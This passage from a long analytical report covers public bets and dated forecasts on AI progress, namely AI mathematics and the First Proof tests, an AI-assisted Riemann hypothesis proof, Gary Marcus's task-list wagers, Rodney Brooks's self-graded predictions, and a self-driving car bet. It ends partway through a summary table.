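The AI also had to be able to do this repeatedly. A reader asked whether a few successes in several thousand runs would be enough, and someone who was evidently Litt replied that he took the limit to apply to the average cost of a successful paper. If each run cost $100,000 and one in fifty succeeded, a successful paper would cost $5 million on average and the AI would fail. He made an exception for something like an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which would be enough on its own.

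One trader calculated from these terms that an AI that met the standard could match the yearly output of the *Annals*, about 40 papers, for $4 million. A hundred times that output would cost $400 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford, and the trader guessed that it would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. The weak point of the calculation turned out to be its assumption that the AI could write papers of every kind.

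After the Olympiad result, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants average an hour and a half per problem, and said that the need for long-term planning and a lack of training data might hold AI back in research. He allowed that some of these obstacles might soon disappear.

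### First Proof

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians tested AI on their own research. Their project, First Proof, published ten lemmas, the smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. All ten came from the team's unreleased papers, so no model could have trained on the proofs. Anyone had a week to try to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models had proved only two of the lemmas in the team's own trials. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved five, and Google's Aletheia system proved six, though experts disagreed about one of the six.

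Litt said the models had performed better than he expected, although they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The results prompted him to write an essay in which he said he now expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* excerpts the essay. He thought he had misjudged even existing models, and that this had shown more in the tone of his comments than in their content. He described the required standard as that of "the best few papers published in 2025", which is higher than that of an ordinary *Annals* paper, so he was not lowering the standard to make his forecast look right.

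Nobody could check whether people had helped the companies' models in February, so First Proof ran the systems itself in the second round. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes the results from June.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Ten lemmas from the team's unreleased papers | Ten questions that ten researchers had solved but not published |
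| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof |
| Which models | Any, including unreleased ones | Publicly available ones only |
| Best score | 6, with one proof in dispute | 6 |
| Problems that at least one system solved | About 8 | 7 |

The best system in June, from ETH Zurich, used ChatGPT to write proofs and a council of models from three companies to check and improve them. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, thought the three unsolved problems were further from the existing literature than the others, though not necessarily harder. She also found that several solutions to one problem copied phrases from an earlier paper without citing it. A model can't recite the answer to an unpublished problem, but it can still adapt a proof of something similar, as mathematicians do.

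The article's headline was misleading. People scored ten out of ten by design, because the organizers had chosen only questions that somebody had already solved. Each person had answered one question from their own research, while each AI system had to attempt all ten. With so few problems, a score of 6 is also compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

The organizers allowed only public models, which let them control the test but excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Stronger results followed within weeks. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten open problems in mathematics. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that on October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. The June scores may have been accurate for the models that First Proof tested,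 but they were a poor guide to what AI could do by autumn.

### A concession before the condition

Litt conceded in early August, days after OpenAI's announcement and less than 18 months after making the bet. He told Be Giant that no AI had yet met the condition but that he expected one to very soon. He had been wrong about the speed of progress and about how AI would do mathematics.

A person with the seemingly complete knowledge that the models had in 2025 would almost certainly have been doing very good mathematics. The models weren't, so Litt inferred that they lacked some important abilities. Some of these proved easier to acquire than he had expected, and the models didn't need others because they were so far beyond people in other respects. He had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, he found that the models were doing excellent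 work in a fairly small part of what mathematicians do.

Litt had raised this possibility in a 2025 comment on the Manifold market. He said it wasn't clear how to settle the bet if models could produce great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and that in an unclear case he would lean toward Besiroglu. His concession was consistent with that, and it is more convincing because he was the judge and ruled against himself. But he had meant the bet as a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research. By his own account in August they did not, so Besiroglu won the bet before the disagreement behind it was settled.

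### The Riemann hypothesis

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says that certain points where a function equals zero all lie on one line, which limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln *x* is prime. Adding up 1/ln *x* for the numbers below one million predicts about 78,628 primes, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million.

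On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement. Häggström adds that Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. In September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the hypothesis. One of the tasks in Marcus's own bets is to turn written proofs into a form that computers can check.

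A central estimate of 2035 does not rule out a proof in 2026. If the chance of a proof were the same every year, that estimate would imply about an 8% chance within the next twelve months and a little under 1% within 40 days. Claude did worse when someone asked it about a 40-day window, giving 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It later identified its biggest mistake as ignoring the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

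Forecasters had little evidence about when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. Benchmark scores usually rise in steps that a forecaster can extrapolate, but a conjecture goes from unproved to proved all at once. As Litt had learned, a century and a half of human failure is also a poor guide to how hard a problem will be for a machine with different strengths. The most useful evidence was a partial result from October, when AI proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of Riemann's line. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a full proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he relied on the partial result when he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. One of his readers had bet a penny that someone would settle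 the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

The Metaculus forecast correctly moved earlier, by at least five years in four months. But anyone who could see that it was likely to keep moving earlier should have lowered their own estimate at once. Mowshowitz suspects that many participants had not updated old entries, so the published date was probably later than the one active forecasters expected.

Many people had also named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". After the proof, Yudkowsky called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that one could suspect AI's earlier successes came on famous problems that happened to suit it. That suspicion is much weaker for a problem people chose beforehand, which is a strong argument for naming problems in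 advance, whatever one thinks the proof warns of.

It is less clear what the proof does warn of. Sutherland had imagined a frightening machine that could produce the proof, whereas Yudkowsky worried that the methods would carry over to any task with a reliable test, including improving AI itself. Someone else suggested that the problem may just have been easier than people expected. Nate Soares, a researcher who works with Yudkowsky, accepted this but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might also be easier than expected. His reply shows why an easier problem would not be much comfort, but not how closely mathematical research is related to AI research.

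The proof did not clearly meet Litt's exception for Riemann either, because the exception required an autonomous proof. Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

Some traders then became much more optimistic that someone would soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week, the market price for someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. By Bayes' rule, a jump that large makes sense only if the week's news was at least 19 times as likely to appear if someone was going to settle the question by then as if nobody was. Mowshowitz thought the traders had overreacted, but also that 5% had been too low.

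## Gary Marcus's wagers on general intelligence

There is no agreed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so Gary Marcus has bet on it by replacing the term with lists of tasks.

In *The New Yorker* in 2012, Marcus compared deep learning, the method behind language models, to a better ladder, which doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. His main reason, given in the 2022 open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, was that AI systems have trouble with unusual cases. Everyday situations supply so much data that a system trained on them looks nearly finished, but rare situations supply very little, and new ones keep arising. People can handle them by reasoning from incomplete information, while he thought current systems were doing something closer to looking up answers in a table. He thought researchers should keep deep learning but would need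 to combine it with other tools, and that seven years might well be too short to invent those tools and make them work together.

### Two offers to Elon Musk

The letter was a reply to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had also worked on the Winograd schemas, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

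- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

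Musk would win if AI completed at least three of the tasks, because Marcus thought that one or two would not show general intelligence. The author Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) wrote in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was a hunch. Musk did not reply.

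In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, and the investor Damion Hankejh proposed raising it to $10 million. In his letter *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus asked Musk whether he would accept, but did not list any tasks or define "smarter". Musk does not appear to have accepted this offer either.

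AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, called it "mostly false" and said it was hard to evaluate because AI's abilities were uneven. With ten million dollars at stake, it would have been much harder to evaluate. Musk had meanwhile said that superintelligence would come in 2026 "for sure" if it didn't come in 2025.

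Musk's silence is very weak evidence of what he believed. Wadhwa and Marcus described half a million dollars as "chump change" to him, so he would probably have ignored the offer whether or not he trusted his own forecast. The offer is slightly better evidence of what Marcus believed, because he would have had to find $100,000 if Musk had said yes, though he was risking less than it seems if he expected no answer.

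The list of tasks was useful even without an opponent, because other people could make forecasts about it. In January 2025, the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 96% forecast that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's five tasks before 2030. Forecasters therefore expected that Musk would have won, or nearly won, the bet if he had accepted it. That April, traders on the market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* gave the novel task alone a 96% chance.

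### The bet with Miles Brundage

Miles Brundage agreed to bet against Marcus on December 30, 2024. He had just left OpenAI after six years, most recently as an adviser on its readiness for AGI. Brundage would win if AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They also pledged to donate their own stakes whatever happened, so the result decides only who chooses where the $22,000 goes.

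They left out cooking and other physical work so the bet would not depend on robots. They kept the other four tasks from 2022 but, to guard against contamination, required the movies and novels to be new and barred the AI from reading reviews. This mattered because models could already discuss familiar books in 2022, as a passage on the page *Gary Marcus* noted at the time.

| Task | What judges can check | What they must decide for themselves |
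|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new movie and summarize it without spoilers | Whether the summary invents events | Whether the AI knows when to laugh |
| 2. Answer questions about new novels | Whether answers fit the plot | Whether it understands what the text only implies |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | Whether the facts have reliable sources | Whether the writing is engaging |
| 4. Master the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Progress and time taken | How many games "almost any" means |
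| 5. Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length, and any bugs that testers find | How much borrowed code is too much |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | How much people helped | Literary quality |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | How much people helped | Dramatic quality |
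| 9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Whether the result is right, and how much people helped | Whether it shifts a paradigm |
| 10. Convert mathematical proofs into checkable form | Whether a proof checker accepts the result | Whether the formal theorem matches the original |

The list favors Marcus more than the eight-out-of-ten threshold suggests. Brundage loses if AI fails three tasks, and three of them require prize-level work with little or no human help, so he could lose even if AI did the other seven. One reader commented under the announcement that these three tasks were verging on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. At the odds he accepted, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, that would require AI to have about an 89% chance of doing each one. Forecasters on Metaculus gave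 Brundage a 17% chance of winning in January 2025.

The terms are less strict about how the AI does the tasks. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may tailor a system somewhat, since a person also needs to have seen movies before writing a good screenplay. As a rough guide, each task may use $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide what was feasible by the deadline. They may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, for instance because it has no commercial value. This rule avoids the problem in Tromp's Go bet, where the author of the strongest program declined to take part. It also helps because nobody is likely to spend $10 million on ten trials to settle a bet with $22,000 at stake. But the judges may have to estimate what a system would have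 done, and the losing side can dispute an estimate more easily than a test result.

### The tasks in late 2026

Nobody appears to have run proper trials on the bet's terms, so the evidence on each task is indirect.

AI is probably closest to passing the novel-reading task. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought it could perhaps already pass it, and models have improved a great deal since then. Movies are harder because the system also has to see what is happening. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the leading models' remaining mistakes on easy questions were visual.

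The best evidence on video games comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar games with the more favorable harness. Those games were turn-based and played on a small grid, while "almost any new video game" presumably includes fast, three-dimensional ones. In July, two months before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience on a benchmark built around a complex board game.

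The obituaries and legal briefs depend mainly on reliability. A developer could have software look up every case and source before the system submits its work, and the budget should easily cover this. The code task is awkward to judge because testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left. A strict judge could fail most large human-written programs.

The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence on the proof task. An AI that can help write 17 million lines of formal mathematics can probably translate many ordinary papers, though translating someone else's argument faithfully is a somewhat different skill.

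The Riemann proof is also a candidate for the discovery task, but a weak one. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and said he had heard of no new concepts or techniques in it. He compared it to Deep Blue's win at chess, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much else. Marcus has a stake in this reading, because he wins the bet if AI fails all three prize-level tasks. Still, the terms do require "little or no human involvement", and the judges would first have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery. Brundage has another year for a better candidate to appear.

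Evidence is scarcest for the books and screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check on one forecaster's predictions, covers the similar task of making an original text game from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as an admired example of the form. The AI models that the forecaster consulted agreed that this was "pretty clearly not met yet". Even if an AI wrote a superb novel, the judges might not recognize it as one, since prize juries choose from a large field every year and critics often disagree with their choices.

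On this evidence, Brundage would probably need AI to succeed at all seven of the other tasks, plus a generous ruling on a scientific or mathematical discovery, to win. His chances look better than they did in January 2025, but the structure of the list still favors Marcus. But a win for Marcus would not show that AI lacks general intelligence, because hardly any person could do eight of the ten tasks either. The two men agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence *for* generality.

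### Clarifications or changes?

The two men have amended the terms since publishing them. The obituary task originally asked for engaging, brief pieces without obvious hallucinations (made-up facts). They later added a requirement, labeled a clarification, that the obituaries match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. Longer obituaries are harder because each additional fact is another chance to make a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its facts right has a 90% chance of stating ten facts without an error, but only a 55% chance of stating sixty.

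The proof task changed in the other direction. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later bet against Besiroglu, objected to the original wording, "arbitrary" proofs, because a proof in a research paper often relies on many earlier papers that nobody has put into checkable form. After Litt discussed it with Davis, the bettors limited the test to proofs that cite only what existing libraries of formal mathematics contain, or that would need only a certain number of extra pages to build on those libraries. They have not yet announced that number. The AI must convert 20 such papers from different areas and get all 20 right.

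A system would need to succeed on about 97% of such papers to have an even chance of a perfect score of 20 out of 20. The creator of the market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take*, which uses the 2022 wording of the same task, interpreted the task more leniently and decided to accept success on 75% of the proofs posted that year to the preprint server arXiv. A system that only just met that standard would have a 0.3% chance of converting 20 out of 20.

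Both amendments change the bet, whatever they are called, because some system could pass under one wording and fail under the other. The obituary amendment helps Marcus, while the narrower proof task, which Marcus and Brundage openly describe as "softening/clarifying", mostly helps Brundage. Neither amendment looks like an attempt to escape a result, since both men agreed to the terms and no system had clearly passed either task.

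In June 2024 Marcus also amended his offer to Musk, acting alone, to require that a single system do the three tasks. He said that three separate systems would obviously not count as general. The requirement fits the reason he gave in 2022 for asking for three tasks, but the original offer didn't include it. An opponent who had accepted that offer could fairly have refused the addition.

### The forecast for 2025

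In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, written just after he made the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he reported that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had come true.

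Taylor also marked the four-task forecast as correct. It was not very risky. A related market listed beside *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four of the tasks in 2025, so traders already thought Marcus would probably be right. If he was 95% sure, he scored log₂(95/72), or about 0.4 bits, against the market by the formula Christiano used for his bet with Yudkowsky.

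The count of 16 out of 17 is harder to interpret. Several of the predictions were that existing problems, such as hallucinations and "reasoning flubs", would persist. Marcus didn't specify how low the error rate would have to fall for him to be wrong, so a few bad answers in December would have been enough to prove him right.

Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. In September 2026, however, OpenAI welcomed its customers to the AGI era. Marcus had expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than his earlier ones, because he thought the field was becoming more open to new ideas.

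### Has Marcus shifted his claims?

Critics say that Marcus replaces each disproved claim with a new one. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander pointed out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. The post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* makes a similar complaint about reasoning models, which can check their own work. It also objects to his boast of having warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out, arguing that scaling clearly had not run out yet.

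Marcus's reply is partly reasonable. He has named the same general weaknesses since 2001, including compositionality, factual accuracy and reasoning, and a developer who fixes ten published examples has not necessarily fixed the underlying weakness. But his position also requires some result that would count as fixing it. A list of tasks with a threshold can define that result, while a list of errors can't because anyone can add another.

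Marcus's thresholds have risen, though. In 2022 an AI could have won the bet for Musk by understanding movies and novels and writing good code. In the Brundage bet it must also do at least one thing worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. The best defense is that Brundage was making a bolder forecast than Musk. According to Taylor's collection, Brundage expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. He and Marcus also took their tasks partly from an essay about matching leading humans. But anyone who treats both lists as definitions of AGI has made the definition harder to meet.

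Others credit Marcus with making checkable claims. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who had coined "AGI" in its current sense, was happy with Marcus's 2022 definition, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought that the five tasks would signify real progress. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from Marcus's posts from 2022 to 2026 and found that the testable ones had held up more often than not. A simple count gives easy claims as much weight as hard ones, so it is better evidence of Marcus's diligence than of his theory. The podcaster Andrew Keen called Marcus's warnings "eerily accurate". Marcus has also admitted mistakes, writing that he was "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI could raise another large round.

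The most important change may be that Marcus has narrowed his target. An earlier copy of the bet's announcement calls him a "noted AI skeptic", while the version now on his site, by Marcus and Brundage, calls him a "noted skeptic of generative AI". In his forecasts for 2029, which Manifold lists, he predicts that "pure" language models will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, but that other designs may do better. He attributes much of the success on the Riemann hypothesis to Lean, which checks proofs by explicit rules, and says he predicted in 2024 that such checking would help mathematics more than other fields.

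He may be right about that, but few leading systems are pure language models in his sense anymore. He can therefore count their failures against language models and their successes in favor of the hybrids he has long recommended. He can't do this in his bet with Brundage, because any kind of AI may do the tasks. If hybrid systems manage eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will lose the bet even if he was right about how to build AI systems.

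## Bets and dated predictions on self-driving cars and robots

Marcus and Brundage's bet excluded physical work, where skeptics have a better record than on exams, images or mathematics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has the longest public record. On January 1, 2018, he posted dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight. He complained that pundits took no responsibility for being right or wrong, and promised to grade himself every January until 2050, when he would be 95.

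### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks used three kinds of date. "BY 2020" means that something will happen by 2020, "NET 2028" means "no earlier than" 2028, and "NIML" means "not in my lifetime", or not before 2050. He based the dates on how developed a technology already was. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he expected it to take a long time, and he expected rapid progress only where a version was already in wide use. His milestones for cars concerned sustainable businesses rather than demonstrations.

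As the dates come due, Brooks marks his predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2023 he counted 14 accurate, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. Three years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thought he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. By July 2026 he had judged 34 of his 53 dates, including seven new ones, according to *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Of the 19 still open, five are dated "not in my lifetime".

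| Prediction | Date | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | Not before 2021 (2022 in the original post) | Accurate |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider likes, in part of one major city | Not before 2032 | Seemed to arrive in 2024, but with human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Accurate, judged 18 months early |
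| An accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Accurate: language models |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in public use | 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Not in use before 2028 | Accurate, judged 18 months early |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Accurate, judged 18 months early |

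Of the 34 dates Brooks has judged, 24 are "no earlier than" dates, including all ten about cars. Such a prediction comes true if nothing happens before the date, whatever the reason. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) gave two examples from his own list, special freeway lanes for driverless cars no earlier than 2021 and self-parking garages no earlier than 2023. Both seemed feasible to him, but nobody was building them, and he asked whether he deserved credit. He changed the mark for the lanes to "too optimistic".

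Still, Brooks's dates were bold for their time. He collected 20 predictions about autonomous cars that industry leaders had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that a million autonomous Tesla taxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee pledged to eat all of them if that happened, but there were none on the road by the deadline.

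He graded his prediction about the "next big thing" too generously. In 2022 he noticed that every candidate derived from deep learning, and wrote that if nothing else came along he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". He explains in his 2026 scorecard that language models are a form of deep learning, but he marked the prediction accurate anyway. He was stricter about his prediction of a conversational agent by 2025, ruling that language models didn't qualify because they had no lasting memory of earlier conversations.

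### A driverless taxi with helpers

Brooks's prediction about a taxi service that stops wherever the rider likes matters most for this dispute. Brooks (2025) admitted that Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had predicted. He did not count the prediction as fulfilled because Waymo's staff sometimes help the cars remotely. He introduced a new grade for such cases, "hemming and hawing".

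His 2018 post did not mention remote help. In January 2019 he added that "driverless" ruled out a human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", so he set this condition before Waymo's success. But Waymo's remote helpers don't steer. They might tell a car to go around a truck that isn't going to move, and the car drives itself around it.

In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the rule to allow remote help, but only for the prediction about 50 cities, which he expected to win either way. He would have lost the 2032 prediction under the same change. The wording of that prediction gives him a better objection, since Waymo chooses its own stopping places and rarely drops him right at his house. But that is a fairly small shortfall for a service that arrived eight years early, and "too pessimistic" would be a fairer grade.

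### Atwood against Carmack

In 2022 Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, made a bet with John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if completely autonomous cars that meet "SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030. Atwood bet against this because he thought everyone was underestimating how hard full autonomy is. The loser will give $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice.

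SAE is an engineering body that grades how much of the driving a car does itself. At level 4, nobody in the car has to take over, but the car may work only in a certain area or in certain weather. Level 5 removes those limits. The bet's terms make exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies. Once the passenger gets in and chooses a destination, the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". For the bet, a major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States.

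Robotaxis have since spread a long way. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 cities, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulators' data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). It now operates in six of the country's ten largest cities: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas. Waymo announced on October 14 in *From the road* (2026) that it was opening its San Antonio and San Diego services to anyone with the app.

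Carmack could argue that this is nearly what he predicted. Members of the public can order a car with nobody at the wheel, and they don't have to do anything during the ride. He could also argue that "in major cities" means the car only has to be able to drive there, not on country roads or mountain passes.

Atwood can answer that the phrase covers only where the cars must be available, and that level 5 means they can drive anywhere. Waymo's cars stay inside mapped service areas. According to Waymo, it had not yet begun fully autonomous testing on Dallas freeways when it opened its service there to everyone in August. It had stopped using freeways elsewhere in May, after several safety incidents, and did not resume until the end of July. Brooks complained in January that Waymo had promised nothing for cities with regular heavy snow. That objection became weaker in September, when the company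 opened in Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

Atwood has the better case on the wording. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that no company claimed to have reached level 5, and a service that operates only in chosen areas is level 4 at best.

Some of the terms would still be open to dispute if a company came close to meeting them. "Zero human attention" may refer only to the passenger or also to staff in a control room. Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter, or about one every 200 miles. Brooks had relayed reports of help every one or two miles, but the regulator's figure appears to count only stops, so the two aren't directly comparable.

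The exception for emergencies is vague too. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sometimes sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Carmack might call that an emergency, while Atwood might say that a human driver would have treated the intersection as a four-way stop. The published terms don't name a judge to settle such a dispute.

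Nobody can test a car on every road in all weather, so the result may depend on whether a company claims that its cars have reached level 5. A company that makes its money in selected cities has little reason to make that claim. Atwood could therefore win in 2030 even if robotaxis are carrying millions of people a day.

### Ability and deployment

Brooks's car predictions are mainly about how widely companies deploy the technology. Atwood and Carmack bet mainly on ability, though they also required commercial availability. A capable car may go unused for lack of a permit or paying customers, while a less capable one can carry passengers if enough people stand by to help it.

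Counts of rides and cities are evidence of deployment. So is Waymo's expansion within a week in October, which Lambert (2026) describes in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Even these numbers depend on definitions. After the September launches, Compton counted 14 cities, while Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

How often the cars hit things or need help is better evidence of their ability. In California, reported collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter to 201 in the third while the cars drove 18% farther, a drop of about 40% per mile. However, the regulator counts even the slightest contact, and the mix of driving had changed. The cars seem to have become safer, but they still stopped for remote help as often as before, at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles.

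Brooks thinks that people confuse the two because research, hype and deployment move at different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware longer. He first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always make the mistake of thinking "this time is different".

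This is close to Caplan's argument that most new technologies fall short of what was promised, which misled him when he bet on exams. The argument has held up better for cars, but that may not last. Brooks called 38% annual growth in SpaceX's rocket launches very high for a complex technology, but Waymo's paid rides have, on average, more than doubled each year since May 2024. In July Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of 2026, and it has already passed that. He will probably still be right that it won't reach 50 before 2028, because it would have to more than triple its number of cities in about a year.

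### Why physical tasks have held out longer

Reliability is part of the answer. A language model that scored 99.5% on a benchmark would have saturated it. Waymo's cars in California drive at least 99.5% of their miles without stopping for remote help, but they still stop for it about 1,760 times a day. A car also can't undo a collision the way a model can discard a bad proof and try again.

Unusual situations cause many of the failures, as Marcus argued about AI in general. In November 2025 a delivery truck stood outside Brooks's house with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in the road to block it because he feared for the truck's driver. He thinks any human driver would have seen the problem and turned around.

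Regulation adds delays that have little to do with how well a machine works. California's regulator had to approve Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego, whereas a developer can usually release a better language model without regulatory approval. Companies must also build, clean, charge and repair the machines. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

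Robots in homes have further to go than cars. Barnett gave up on most of his 2022 list but still defended the dishwashing robot, and Marcus predicted that home robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product". Brooks's July review supports both. He had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps, and no plausible demonstration of one that could carry a package from a van into a house. He did not deny that robots work elsewhere, and his own company has wheeled robots in warehouses and factories across North America that he says need no remote operators. He has a stake in the argument, because his company competes for attention and money with the human-shaped robots he criticizes.

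A robot's failure is also weaker evidence about AI than a language model's, because the robot's body may be the cause. For example, cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone. A lighter robot does less damage when it falls, but it is too weak to hold up an old person.

When a robot fails at a task, having a person control it remotely can help show whether the hardware or the software is at fault. If the person succeeds, the problem is probably the software. According to Brooks's January scorecard, companies used human operators whenever they showed their robots handling objects in front of an audience, which suggests that the hardware was more capable than the AI for those tasks. But Brooks thinks no current robot can sense and control force well enough to help someone out of bed safely, so a better AI model alone would not prove him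 wrong.

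## How tests were gamed and claims revised

The table compares the main cases. Unless noted, the fourth column gives the time from when the critic set the test or made the claim to when a machine passed the test or a bet ended.

| Test or bet | Critic's claim | Who judged | How long it lasted | Result | Did the critic change his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus on chess, 1965 | Digital computers were near their limit | Nobody; he set no standard | 2 years | Lost to Mac Hack | No |
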